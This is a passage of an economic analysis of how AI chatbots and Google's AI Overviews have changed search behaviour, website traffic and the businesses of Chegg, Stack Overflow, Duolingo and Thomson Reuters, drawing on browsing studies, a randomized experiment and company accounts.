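*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tracked people instead of websites, using desktop browsing records from more than a million Americans in 2022 and 2023. The records included 2,041 households that took up ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard. A household counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive weeks in which it used a chatbot. The study used difference-in-differences to compare households that had adopted with households that would adopt later but hadn't yet. It left out people who never adopted, who may differ from adopters in other ways.

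In the first three weeks, adopters made about 18 more searches a week, probably because the definition of adoption picks out weeks when people were busy at their computers. Searches then went back to normal for about four months. From week 20, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week than their earlier average of 32.7, a fall of 21.7%. Padilla and colleagues think people needed the time to learn which questions a chatbot could answer.

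The table gives the changes from week 20 onwards. Except for searches and ads, the figures count browser requests to websites, so one visit can produce many. The rows on education sites, Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit cover only households that used them at least ten times in the year.

| Weekly activity | Average before adoption | Change | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −7.1 | 5% |
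| Searches with a question word | 3.8 | −1.3 | 1% |
| Searches for a website's name only | 0.8 | −0.2 | no |
| The 500 largest websites | 2,928 | +349 | no |
| All other websites | 1,397 | −367 | 10% |
| Education sites | 170 | −152 | 5% |
| Stack Overflow | 0.9 | −0.6 | 10% |
| Wikipedia | 13.9 | −1.1 | no |
| Reddit | 14.4 | +12.7 | no |
| Display ads seen | 161 | −122 | 10% |
| Search ads seen | 14.7 | −1.9 | no |

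Searches that were questions fell by a third, but people kept typing website names into Google to reach those sites. Chatbots at the time gave no links, so they couldn't be used for this.

Adopters' requests fell most, by 41.8%, for the roughly 4.5 million small websites that share the bottom quarter of all traffic. The seven giant sites that share the top quarter had no detectable loss. Small sites depend more on people finding them through search, but we can't tell from the average whether good specialist sites lost as much as poor ones.

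The estimates are less precise than they appear in the headline. The standard error on the fall in search is 3.5, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 1% to 43%. The estimated loss for online learning platforms, part of the education row, is 124 requests a week, which is more than the average of 56. That can happen if the comparison households were increasingly using these sites, or if a few very heavy users drive the result. The direction of the estimate is more believable than its size. The result for Wikipedia is weaker still, since a loss of almost all visits would also fit the data.

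The study uses news sites only as a control. Chatbots then had no information about current events, so Padilla and colleagues assumed that adopting one wouldn't change how much news people read. They used visits to news, email and shopping sites to adjust for how active each household was online. Adoption had no significant effect on visits to the three combined, though that estimate is very imprecise too. Without the adjustment, the estimated fall in searches is larger, at 9.7 a week, so the result for search doesn't depend on it.

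All of these data predate live web access, because almost every chatbot in 2022 and 2023 answered only from its training data. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) took the same approach with data from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. Among 1,008 adopting households, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo again rose briefly, but had fallen by about 39% by weeks 20 to 30.

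However, households choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who starts a new job may need both a chatbot and a search engine at first, and less of both once they have settled in. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose date OpenAI chose. On 5 February 2025, the company opened web search to people using ChatGPT without an account, and the researchers compared those people with earlier users of Google's Gemini. The newly eligible households used ChatGPT more but made about as many ordinary searches as before. Only those who had searched little beforehand cut back, by 36%. So the 39% may overstate what ChatGPT caused, although the February comparison measures only the effect of adding web search for people who already had a chatbot. According to PPC Land, an earlier version of the paper found that the wider access reduced searches by 9.4%, rising to 17.0% after twenty weeks.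 Because the estimates changed this much between drafts, they shouldn't be given much weight on their own.

Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the direction of the effect in *Beyond Search*. In browsing data from 2019 to 2024, people who adopted chatbots went on to visit more different websites, and their searches rose for a short time. That early rise is consistent with the other two studies. Visiting more different websites also doesn't necessarily mean making more visits, since a person can look at more sites while reading fewer pages on each. People also visited more sites when they used a chatbot and a search engine in one sitting (20.8, against 17.1 with search alone), but the chatbot may not be the cause, because harder tasks probably call for both tools.

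Searches that move to ChatGPT mostly stop producing visits to websites. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. If each session replaced one query, websites would lose about five-sixths of the visits from those queries. But many ChatGPT sessions are for drafting or coding and would never have been searches.

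### A randomized experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, let chance decide who saw AI answers, which removes the question of why people use them. They recruited 1,065 Americans who searched with Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded two weeks of browsing between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The extension assigned them at random to three groups:

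- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension deleted them and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the second group, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without an overview.

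They revised their April draft in June 2026, and Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, gives the new headline figures. The changes were small:

| Searches that trigger an AI Overview | Shown | Hidden | Effect of the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid results per search, June | 0.37 | 0.62 | −39.8% |
| Clicks on unpaid results per search, April | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
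| Zero-click searches, June | 73% | 54% | +34.5% |
| Zero-click searches, April | 72% | 54% | +33% |
| Clicks on ads per search, April | 0.02 | 0.02 | none detected |

On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the extension changed nothing else.

The 39.8% applies only when an overview appears, which happened on 41% of searches. A website whose visitors make the same mix of searches would lose about 0.41 × 39.8%, or 16%, of its visits from Google.

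Overviews could still help websites if they led people to search more. In the April draft, people who saw Google as usual made an average of 98 searches over the two weeks, and those without overviews made about 5 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Total clicks are better evidence than the number of searches. On searches that triggered an overview, people made about 16 clicks to websites in two weeks when they saw the overviews, and 7.6 more when they didn't. The overviews' own links accounted for about 8% of all clicks, according to Agarwal and Sen.

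The experiment also provides a check on Pew's method of comparing searches with and without a summary. With the overviews hidden, searches that would have triggered one got 0.61 clicks, against 0.66 for all other searches. Google does pick searches that people click on slightly less even without an overview, but the difference is small enough that Pew's method would have given nearly the right answer here.

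People without overviews were just as satisfied. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. More than 95% of them said they hadn't noticed any change or weren't sure. Perhaps an overview only saves a click that was little trouble anyway. The survey questions may also be too general to detect a small convenience, though they did detect the larger change to AI Mode.

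Google says the clicks remaining after an overview are "higher-quality clicks". The June revision tested this by measuring how often people went straight back to Google, how often they left within ten seconds and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference on any of these measures.

The AI Mode results are only exploratory, because many people left that group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others found ways to force Google back to a plain page of links. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode better than those who left, so the group no longer matched the other two. The people who stayed clicked on 0.36 outside links per search, against 0.53 for people with ordinary Google. The 0.36 is, if anything, too high, because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. Even the people who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower.

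The participants were paid survey-takers at desktop computers, so they may not be typical even though they were randomly assigned. Two weeks is also too short to see habits change. The experiment couldn't measure what happens when everyone gets overviews and websites respond, for instance by putting up paywalls or closing.

### Wikipedia and Reddit

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures how Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. All American users had AI Overviews from May 2024, but Google didn't start introducing them in the European Union until early 2025. Using the search visit counts that Wikipedia's owner publishes for each article, the paper compares about 500,000 English articles with the same articles in German, and a similar set with the French versions. Between May and December 2024, search visits to the English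 articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, a drop of about 100 million visits a month.

An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at about 15%, and other papers still cite that figure. The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison group. It is 16.5% when the comparison is with Japanese articles over a shorter period, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan use that result only as evidence of the direction of the effect, because the Japanese readership is so different.

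The 5% loss averages over many people who never saw an overview, so it can be consistent with Agarwal and Sen's 40%. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If all the loss came from there, American visits fell by about 13%, and if overviews appeared on 41% of American searches, visits from searches that showed one fell by about 30%. This estimate is rough. Overviews were probably rarer in 2024, which would make the true figure higher, but Britain and India got them that August, which would make it lower.

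Reddit seems to have gained activity from Google's AI Overviews. Google doesn't cite sexually explicit Reddit communities in the overviews, although its ordinary results include them, so Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used them as the comparison group for the rest of Reddit. The study covered 105,012 communities in all. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the non-explicit communities rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting by 12.4%, relative to the explicit ones. The increase in comments was 2.3 times as large in communities focused on opinion and personal experience as in those focused on facts.

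Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing else affected the two kinds of community differently after August 2024, which is a strong assumption when comparing ordinary forums with pornographic ones. American users had already had AI overviews for three months by then, so the "before" period contains some of the effect. Comments also don't measure visits, since Reddit could gain contributors while losing the silent readers who see most of the ads.

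Studies of chatbots and studies of AI Overviews can get different results for the same site and all be right. A chatbot affects only people who choose to use it, while Google puts overviews in front of anyone who searches. Early chatbots also made up facts, so careful users still checked Wikipedia, whereas an overview draws on Wikipedia and shows the fact before the link. But overviews link to their sources, which the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 didn't do, so an overview can bring a site visitors as well as take them away.

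Links alone can't explain Reddit's gain, because Google's overviews cite Wikipedia very often too. Zhang and colleagues think the type of content explains the difference. A summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, but someone who wants to know what living in Paris is like may still want to read the discussion. This advantage may not last. After Google launched AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, communities based on experience no longer gained more comments than those based on facts.

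Some of the disagreement is also statistical noise. Padilla and colleagues' estimate for Wikipedia is so imprecise that it is easily consistent with a 5% loss. Their result for Stack Overflow, where visits did fall, is easier to compare because other researchers have measured that site directly.

### Google's own business

Google disputes much of this research. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks were "relatively stable" and blamed reports of decline on "flawed methodologies". But many websites could still lose many clicks while the total stays stable, because clicks can shift from small sites to large ones. Clicks per search can also fall without reducing the total if people search more for other reasons.

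Google also points out, correctly, that overviews don't appear on every search. The share varies a lot with the kind of search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview on 13.7% of them, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions. If searches with an overview send 39.8% fewer visits, as in the experiment, a site that people find through questions would lose about 26% of its search visits, and one that people find through trending topics would lose about 5%.

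The websites' losses haven't obviously hurt Google's search business. Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on ads, although ad clicks are so rare that they could have missed a small change. Xu and colleagues found display ads on at least half of the pages that overviews cite, so a lost visit often costs the publisher money, while Google's own ads still appear beside the overview. In the third quarter of 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported higher revenue from search advertising but lower revenue from Google Network, which places ads on other companies' websites. Similarly, Padilla and colleagues found that people who adopted chatbots saw far fewer display ads but about as many search ads.

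Those accounts are from a year before OpenAI said, in November 2026, that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. OpenAI counted only requests for which ChatGPT searched the web. Shi and colleagues note that the news report gives no source for the Google figure. We also can't tell from the ratio whether Google has lost searches, because ChatGPT could have reached a fifth partly through questions that nobody would have typed into a search engine. In Shi and colleagues' data, the share of households that used Google each month stayed near 49% until July 2025, while ChatGPT's share rose from 4.6% to a peak of almost 8%. Households may still have made fewer Google searches each.

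Google said in 2026 that AI Mode, its own substitute for web search, had passed a billion monthly users, but SparkToro found that only 0.34% of American searches moved into it early that year. Both figures can be right if many people have tried AI Mode but few use it often.

Google's search revenue is most at risk from the loss of searches that advertisers pay for. So far the evidence of such a loss is weak. Shi and colleagues found that visits from ordinary search to software tools and to brands' own shops fell after ChatGPT's web search opened to everyone in February 2025, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level. If that result holds up in newer data, Google will start to lose revenue along with the websites.

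## Testing what happened to homework help, programming answers and images

Losing visits from Google hurt Chegg badly because it relied on those visits to find students who would subscribe. Chegg, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and stock image sellers were among the first to compete with AI, so the evidence on them goes back furthest. Chegg and Stack Overflow also had problems before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which makes it easy to blame AI for too much.

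### Chegg's decline

Chegg's main product gives students step-by-step answers to homework questions for about $20 a month. Its revenue peaked in 2021, according to *Chegg bets big on the AI that nearly broke it* (Jones, 2025). Chegg reported that revenue slipped by 1% to $767 million in 2022. Revenue then fell to $716 million in 2023, $618 million in 2024 and $377 million in 2025. Chegg (2026) reported $51.8 million for the second quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes gives $46.5 million for the third. If the other two quarters match Chegg's forecasts, revenue for 2026 will be just under $200 million, about a quarter of the peak.

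Subscriber numbers are harder to compare because Chegg has counted them in different ways. It had 5.0 million subscribers in the last quarter of 2022. Chegg (2025) reported 2.6 million for the second quarter of 2025, which is 48% fewer. But Chegg's *CHGG Q4 2022 Earnings Call* also gives a figure of more than 8 million for 2022, which apparently includes everyone who subscribed at any time that year. Comparing that annual figure with the quarterly 2.6 million would wrongly suggest a 68% loss. In February 2026 the company said only that Chegg Study, its main service, had "more than a million" students.

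Chegg's subscription price barely changed, from roughly $20 a month in 2023 to $19.99 in the summer of 2025. In the year to mid-2025, subscription revenue fell 39% and the number of subscribers fell 40%, so nearly all the lost revenue came from losing subscribers. The quality-and-price model predicts this for a seller that holds its price when a free rival arrives. Under the model, Chegg should have cut its price, though even the best price brings in very little when the free rival is almost as good. Chegg was by then testing prices and packages to get more cash out of the business for longer (Chegg, 2026).

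Chegg's first response to ChatGPT was to build its own AI tutor, CheggMate, with OpenAI's technology. According to Prakash (2023), in *Chegg’s shares tumbled nearly 50%*, chief executive Dan Rosensweig told analysts that Chegg had beaten free sites before. The company later rebuilt its site around a chatbot, and its human experts now check the AI's answers instead of answering new questions themselves. In 2025 it began showing answers from ChatGPT and other models beside its own. Jones pointed out that students could get ChatGPT's paid plan for a similar price.

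Chegg announced in November 2024 that it would lay off a fifth of its staff, The Economist reported. Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the American regulator, describes two more rounds of layoffs in 2025 that cut about 640 jobs, or 56% of the workforce. The company closed its American offices and ended the year with 595 employees. Its spending on research and development fell 45%.

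In October 2025, after eight months of considering a sale and other options, Chegg's board decided to turn the company into a business that sells job and language training to employers. Chegg kept its homework service running mainly for the cash. In February 2026 it predicted that training revenue would grow by at least 10% that year, but in the third quarter that revenue was 6% lower than a year before.

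### Separating AI from the other causes

Chegg's pandemic boom ended a year before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 the company cut its revenue forecast and blamed low college enrolment, easier courses and less graded work (Ebrahim, 2021, *Chegg cuts revenue guidance as enrollments fall, shares slump*). But On EdTech's *Fall 2021 Enrollment Drop* (2021) put that autumn's fall in American enrolment at only 2.3%, and a year later Chegg's subscription revenue was still growing by 4% and its subscriber count by 8%. Chegg's growth levelled off when the boom ended, but that can't explain why it lost 40% of its subscribers in the year to mid-2025, when it was telling investors that the next freshman class would be the biggest ever.

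Chegg's revenue fell 7% in the first quarter of 2023, but Rosensweig said the company saw no effect from ChatGPT on new sign-ups until March, so most of that fall must have had other causes.

In August 2025 Chegg blamed its loss of traffic largely on Google's AI Overviews. It was suing Google over them at the time, which gave it a reason to stress that cause. In its annual report, Chegg cited both the overviews and students' growing use of chatbots.

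The results in the previous section show roughly how much the overviews could have hurt Chegg. A site that people find by typing questions into Google would lose about 26% of its search visits. That is a large loss, but it is less than 40%, and some students reach Chegg in other ways. On the other hand, overviews may answer homework questions completely, in which case Chegg lost more than the average site. The comparison suggests that overviews did much of the damage that year and chatbots did some of it, but it doesn't show how much each did.

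Chegg's retention figures don't help to separate the two. Monthly retention rose by 1.17 percentage points in the second quarter of 2025, and the company took this as proof that students who find Chegg still value it. But the students who stayed were probably the keenest, so retention would tend to rise whatever had driven the others away. And students who take every question to ChatGPT never reach Chegg's site, just like those who stop at Google's overview.

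High retention also protects Chegg less than it would most companies, because about a quarter of its users graduate each year. If nobody else cancelled and nobody new signed up, five million subscribers would shrink to about 2.4 million in two and a half years, close to the actual decline between the end of 2022 and mid-2025. In reality students come and go all the time and new ones kept joining, but the calculation shows that a service like this can halve while its retention looks excellent.

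**Changes in teaching.** Jones reports that teachers have replaced take-home quizzes and assignments with tests in class, because students were feeding the questions to chatbots. In NPR's *So long, study guides?*, a department chair at the University of Louisville describes doing the same. Students with less homework need less help from anyone. AI caused this drop in demand too, but not by replacing Chegg, and Chegg wouldn't win those students back by building a better chatbot.

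**Trouble at Chegg itself.** Bad management or a weak brand should have hurt the whole company, so its training business, Chegg Skilling, can serve as a comparison group. The figures come from Chegg's filings and from EconoTimes:

| Revenue ($ million) | Academic Services | Chegg Skilling |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 639.5 | 76.8 |
| 2024 | 543.6 | 74.0 |
| 2025 | 308.3 | 68.7 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 60.2 | 17.6 |
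| Third quarter of 2026 | 30.0 | 16.4 |

Between 2023 and 2025, Chegg's academic business lost 52% of its revenue and its training business lost 11%. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore a loss of 41 percentage points that problems common to both businesses don't explain. This may understate AI's effect, because AI can also teach languages and job skills and so may have caused part of the 11%. But Chegg moved investment towards training, which inflates the estimate. Neither bias looks big enough to account for most of the gap.

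### What receipts show about people who cancelled

Company totals can't show whether the students who left Chegg were the ones using AI. For *35.2% of Chegg Cancelers Already Paid for AI Before Leaving*, the research firm YipitData checked the e-mailed receipts of each American in its panel who cancelled Chegg, to see whether one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity had arrived before the cancellation.

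| Academic year of cancellation | People who cancelled | Already paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 2,771 | 0.1% |
| 2022–23 | 2,180 | 10.8% |
| 2023–24 | 1,693 | 28.3% |
| 2024–25 | 1,088 | 35.2% |

Paying for AI became more common among everybody in those years, so this doesn't by itself show that students were leaving Chegg for ChatGPT. It is more useful to compare subscribers who cancelled with those who stayed. In 2024–25, 36.9% of those who cancelled paid for AI at some point, compared with 33.2% of those who kept Chegg. YipitData does not consider the difference meaningful. With 1,088 people in the first group, chance alone could move its figure by about three points either way.

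Two further results suggest that paying for an AI plan didn't cause people to cancel Chegg. Cancellers who had paid for AI first had typically done so for about a year before they dropped Chegg. Of these, 19.1% came back to Chegg within about a year, compared with 17.0% of cancellers with no AI receipt.

It would be a mistake to conclude that AI didn't replace Chegg, because free use leaves no receipt. ChatGPT has a free plan, AI Overviews cost nothing, and some colleges give students accounts. Suppose the true picture among 100 people in each group were this (invented) one:

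| | Cancelled Chegg | Kept Chegg |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for AI | 37 | 33 |
| Do homework with free AI | 55 | 20 |
| Don't use AI | 8 | 47 |

Here 92 of the 100 people who left use AI, compared with only 53 of those who stayed, yet the receipts show the same small gap that YipitData found. They would also show that gap if free use were identical in both groups, so they neither prove nor disprove that AI replaced Chegg. They only make it unlikely that paying for AI, by itself, separated those who left from those who stayed.

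The study also leaves out students who go straight to ChatGPT and never try Chegg. They matter most because Chegg's trouble was mainly that fewer new students signed up. A better test would compare new students at colleges that gave out free AI accounts early with those at colleges that did so later.

The panel overrepresents men, early adopters of technology and people with high incomes, so the share of all students who pay for AI is probably lower than 35%. Some OpenAI receipts may also be for products other than ChatGPT.

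### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's decline is easier to measure than Chegg's because anyone can count the questions that programmers post there. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted 986 new questions in September 2026, down 99.1% from the 2022 level, which implies about 110,000 a month in 2022.

But the forum's monthly questions had peaked at 207,000 in March 2014 and fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT came out. If they had kept falling at the same average rate, about 8% a year, the forum would still have received roughly 80,000 questions a month in 2026. The old trend explains some of the fall since 2022, but far from all of it.

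A trend line is a weak comparison, though, because something other than AI might have sped up the decline. Two early studies used better comparison groups. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these forums. Some Russian and Chinese programmers surely used ChatGPT anyway, so the true effect was probably larger.

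Using data from October 2021 to March 2023, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that visits and questions on Stack Overflow fell most on the topics that ChatGPT handled best, which is hard to explain by a general loss of interest in the site. Reddit's communities for programmers showed no decline. The people who left Stack Overflow were mostly newer users with few ties to the community. The browsing study by Padilla and colleagues covers much the same period and also found that people who took up chatbots visited Stack Overflow less.

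All three cases are evidence about the chatbots of 2022 and 2023. Malo and colleagues date the arrival of coding agents to February 2025, and a programmer whose agent writes and tests the code may no longer need to ask questions. We therefore can't use the 25% figure to estimate the size of the effect in 2026.

Nobody has isolated AI's share of the later losses. A forum's decline also causes further decline, because when fewer experts read it, questions wait longer for an answer and fewer people ask. The count leaves out deleted questions, so stricter moderation would lower it too.

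ChatGPT couldn't win users from Stack Overflow as a worse but cheaper product, because reading and asking there were always free. It won them by saving effort, since it replied at once and didn't close questions as duplicates. Chegg had a similar weakness when a question wasn't in its archive, because the student had to wait for an expert. In the quality-and-price model, waiting deters customers as a higher price would, but brings the seller no revenue.

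The forum's owner fired about a third of its staff in 2023, according to The Economist. But it earned nothing directly from questions, so a 99% fall in questions doesn't mean a 99% fall in revenue.

### Images

Data from an image marketplace can show how AI affects competing sellers, which the records of Chegg and Stack Overflow can't. Goldberg and Lam found that after an online marketplace began to admit AI-made images, buyers gained variety and quality, but photographers and illustrators who didn't use AI were crowded out.

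The company that runs such a marketplace may benefit from AI images even if many of its contributors lose income. Suppose it sells 1,000 images a month at $10 each and pays contributors $4 per sale. After AI images arrive, it sells 1,200 a month at the same price, 500 of them AI-made. The company's revenue rises by 20%, but contributors who don't use AI now sell 700 images, so their income falls by 30%, from $4,000 to $2,800. A stock-image company's accounts could therefore show growth while most of its older suppliers were being driven out. To see the suppliers' losses, an analyst needs data on payments to contributors, split by whether they use AI.

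The marketplace's records leave out anyone who asks an assistant to draw a picture and so never visits the marketplace. Crowding out inside the marketplace is then only part of what photographers lose, and the marketplace may be losing customers too.

Companies with large archives can also earn money by licensing them, which can hide a fall in ordinary sales. Chegg's content licensing offset $10.8 million of its academic business's losses in 2025. An analyst should exclude licensing income before judging whether customers are still buying.

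### Features of the services hit hardest

The Economist drew three lessons from the companies that generative AI hurt early on, including Chegg and Stack Overflow. Two of the lessons describe the services most at risk. The AI's mistakes did little harm in these services, because programmers usually catch bad code before they release it and a wrong fact in an undergraduate essay rarely matters much. A general assistant could also do the job without special data or adjustment. The third lesson was that a company may be able to protect itself by using AI to build an original product.

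The later evidence suggests two more features. First, one answer was enough, because a student with the solution or a programmer with the fix needed nothing else until the next problem. Second, the business depended on people who came when they had a problem, often through a search engine, so a rival that reached them earlier could take them without anyone cancelling a subscription.

Duolingo, the language-learning app, is a good test of this list because it has the first two features. ChatGPT can teach French passably, and ChatGPT's errors do a learner little harm. Yet 24/7 Wall St. reports that Duolingo's subscription revenue grew 18% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The company also raised its full-year revenue forecast to $1.22 billion. Judged by those two features alone, it should have suffered like Chegg.

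Duolingo lacks the other two features. Someone learning French needs months of practice rather than a single answer, and Duolingo largely sells a reason to come back every day. People open the app out of habit, so they don't go through Google's results page to reach it. Nathan Schultz, who ran Chegg until late 2025, seems to have reached a similar view. He told NPR that he wanted Chegg to work like a fitness app that keeps people moving towards a goal.

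Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. In the second quarter of 2025, Chegg's subscribers fell by 40%, while revenue at its language app, Busuu, grew by 15%. AI is good at both translating and teaching languages, but by 2024 the translation company RWS was in trouble while Duolingo was growing. This may be because a person who needs one document translated is done when the translation arrives.

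This is a small set of cases, and the last two features come from looking at services that had already lost. Almost any small group of winners and losers will differ in some feature that looks important afterwards. The list would be more credible if it correctly predicted which services fail next. Duolingo's results are also mixed, since its revenue per daily user has fallen.

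## Judging whether AI replaces professional databases and paid advice

Most users of Chegg and Stack Overflow needed a single answer, and a wrong one did them little harm. Lawyers, accountants and doctors look things up all day, and a mistake can lose a client's case or injure a patient. That should make the services they pay for harder to replace, but investors doubted it in February 2026, when a new AI tool for legal work caused shares in the companies that sell these services to fall.

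### What professional buyers pay for

A law firm that subscribes to a database of court rulings may be paying for information it can't get elsewhere, accuracy, someone to hold responsible, or a tool that fits how its staff work. A general AI assistant provides some of these much better than others.

Exclusive data is the easiest factor to check. Court rulings and tax codes are public, but a publisher owns its notes on which rulings still stand. Pagano, Collins and Schickele (2026) write in *As Foundational AI Improves, Information Services Providers Can Thrive* that AI companies can copy public datasets but not proprietary content that publishers have refined over decades. A buyer should therefore ask what share of its staff's searches end in proprietary content. If most end in a public document, the buyer is paying mainly for convenience.

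Some publishers now let general assistants search their data. Pagano and colleagues counted at least five such partnerships in company earnings calls covering the second half of 2025. In one version, which they call "bring your own license", only people who already subscribe can reach the data through the assistant. The assistant then complements the database, though the vendor may still sell fewer seats.

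Responsibility for mistakes is often the strongest reason to pay for an adviser but the weakest reason to pay for a database. Database vendors usually limit their liability by contract, so a lawyer who relies on a wrong entry still answers to the client. A general AI assistant offers no more protection. The law firm does take responsibility for its advice, which is part of what its client pays for.

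Fit with daily work includes searching the firm's own files, producing documents in the right format and recording what someone checked. The professionals Pagano and colleagues surveyed tended to use general tools for emails, basic search and summaries, and specialist tools for presentations and for consulting internal documents. A general assistant with access to the firm's files could take over some of that work, so the specialist tools' advantage depends on how much access the firm allows.

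### Comparing accuracy

A fair test gives both tools the same questions, drawn from a firm's real work, and has experts grade the answers without knowing which tool wrote them. It should use the version of each assistant that the firm would buy, with web search turned on. An old or free version of the general assistant makes the specialist tool look better than it is. The graders should also record how long each answer took to check, because a correct answer without a source may take longer to confirm than a mediocre one with links.

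Buyers care about what the tools cost them in time and mistakes, and a simple sum brings these together. The cost of one question is the time spent on it times the hourly cost of staff, plus the chance of an error that nobody catches times the cost of such an error. Take an invented firm whose researchers cost $120 an hour and for which an uncaught error costs $5,000 on average:

| | General assistant | Specialist tool |
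|---|---|---|
| Time to get and check an answer | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Uncaught errors | 1 in 200 | 1 in 400 |
| Cost of time | $60.00 | $40.00 |
| Expected cost of errors | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| Total per question | $85.00 | $52.50 |

The specialist tool saves $32.50 a question. If it costs $200 a month more than the assistant, it pays for itself for anyone who asks at least seven questions a month. If the assistant improves until its answers take 22 minutes and its error rate matches the specialist tool's, the saving drops to $4 a question, and only people who ask more than 50 questions a month should keep their seat. Occasional users would leave first, so the vendor would see firms renew for fewer seats rather than cancel.

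Error rates are the hardest part to measure. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an error rate of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 400 would take a test of roughly 9,000 questions for each tool. A test of 100 questions can show which tool gives better answers overall, but it is too small to show which is less likely to cause serious harm. A vendor can therefore claim for a long time that its tool is safer, and no one will be able to confirm or refute it.

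### BCG's survey of professionals

Pagano and colleagues report a December 2025 survey by their employer, Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice to information companies. It asked 300 people in finance, law, and tax and accounting who use AI at work about general tools and about specialist tools made by information companies. A year earlier, specialist tools had led by 24 percentage points on how little human rework their output needed. In this survey, general tools were 9 points ahead on output that needed no rework. The two kinds were about level on accuracy, completeness and overall satisfaction. Specialist tools did comparatively better among lawyers than in the other professions.

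These are users' opinions rather than graded answers, and users give the two kinds of tool different work. General tools get more of the easy tasks, which could produce the 9-point lead on its own. Suppose the true shares of output needing no rework were these (the numbers are invented):

| | General tool | Specialist tool |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 75% | 80% |
| Hard tasks | 25% | 40% |
| Share of its work that is easy | 80% | 40% |
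| All tasks together | 65% | 56% |

The specialist tool is better at both kinds of task and still comes out 9 points behind.

Almost two-thirds of respondents, about 200 people, used specialist tools. With 300 people rating one kind of tool and 200 rating the other, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9 points.

Chance can't easily explain the swing from 24 points behind to 9 ahead, though, and general tools probably did improve a lot during 2025. But the group rating specialist tools also changed. The share of respondents using them rose from just over a third to almost two-thirds, and the newcomers may be less skilled with the tools, or less keen on them, than the early users. A survey that followed the same people for both years could separate the two explanations.

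The survey is better evidence on whether professionals are switching. Respondents regularly used an average of three AI tools in 2025, up from just over two in 2024, and use of both specialist and general tools grew. So far, professionals seem to be adding tools rather than swapping one for another. That could change when firms review what they are paying for.

BCG advises information companies to launch AI features early, invest in proprietary data and find ways of charging that don't depend on the number of users. As a consultancy, it has some reason to describe a threat as serious but survivable with the right strategy. It found that people who use the AI features in specialist products are much more likely to recommend those products, but this is also weak support for launching AI features early, because people who already like a product are more likely to explore its new features.

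### Thomson Reuters

If assistants were replacing professional databases on a large scale, the damage should appear in the accounts of Thomson Reuters, which sells data and software to lawyers, accountants and companies and owns the Reuters news agency. The figures in Thomson Reuters (2026), its release for the third quarter of that year, show no sign of it:

| Revenue ($ million) | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Organic growth |
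|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Professionals | 721 | 788 | 9% |
| Corporates | 489 | 544 | 10% |
| Tax, Audit & Accounting Professionals | 247 | 276 | 10% |
| Reuters | 207 | 232 | 12% |
| Whole company | 1,658 | 1,833 | 10% |

Organic growth leaves out the effects of exchange rates and of buying and selling businesses.

The headline figure of 10% is a little flattering, because one-off transactions supplied about a quarter of the growth from an eighth of the revenue. Recurring revenue, mostly subscriptions, makes up the other 88% and grew 8% organically, while transaction revenue grew 23%. Recurring revenue is the better guide to whether customers are leaving, but its growth can still hide losses. A vendor that loses 4% of its seats and raises prices by 12.5% also reports growth of 8%. An analyst should check renewal rates and seat counts, which would show whether growth came from higher prices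 or more customers, before relying on the growth rate.

Reuters grew fastest, which trend.at's *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an* (2026) attributes to higher income from licensing news to train AI. An analyst should exclude licensing income, as with Chegg, but this changes little here because the three professional divisions together also grew 10%.

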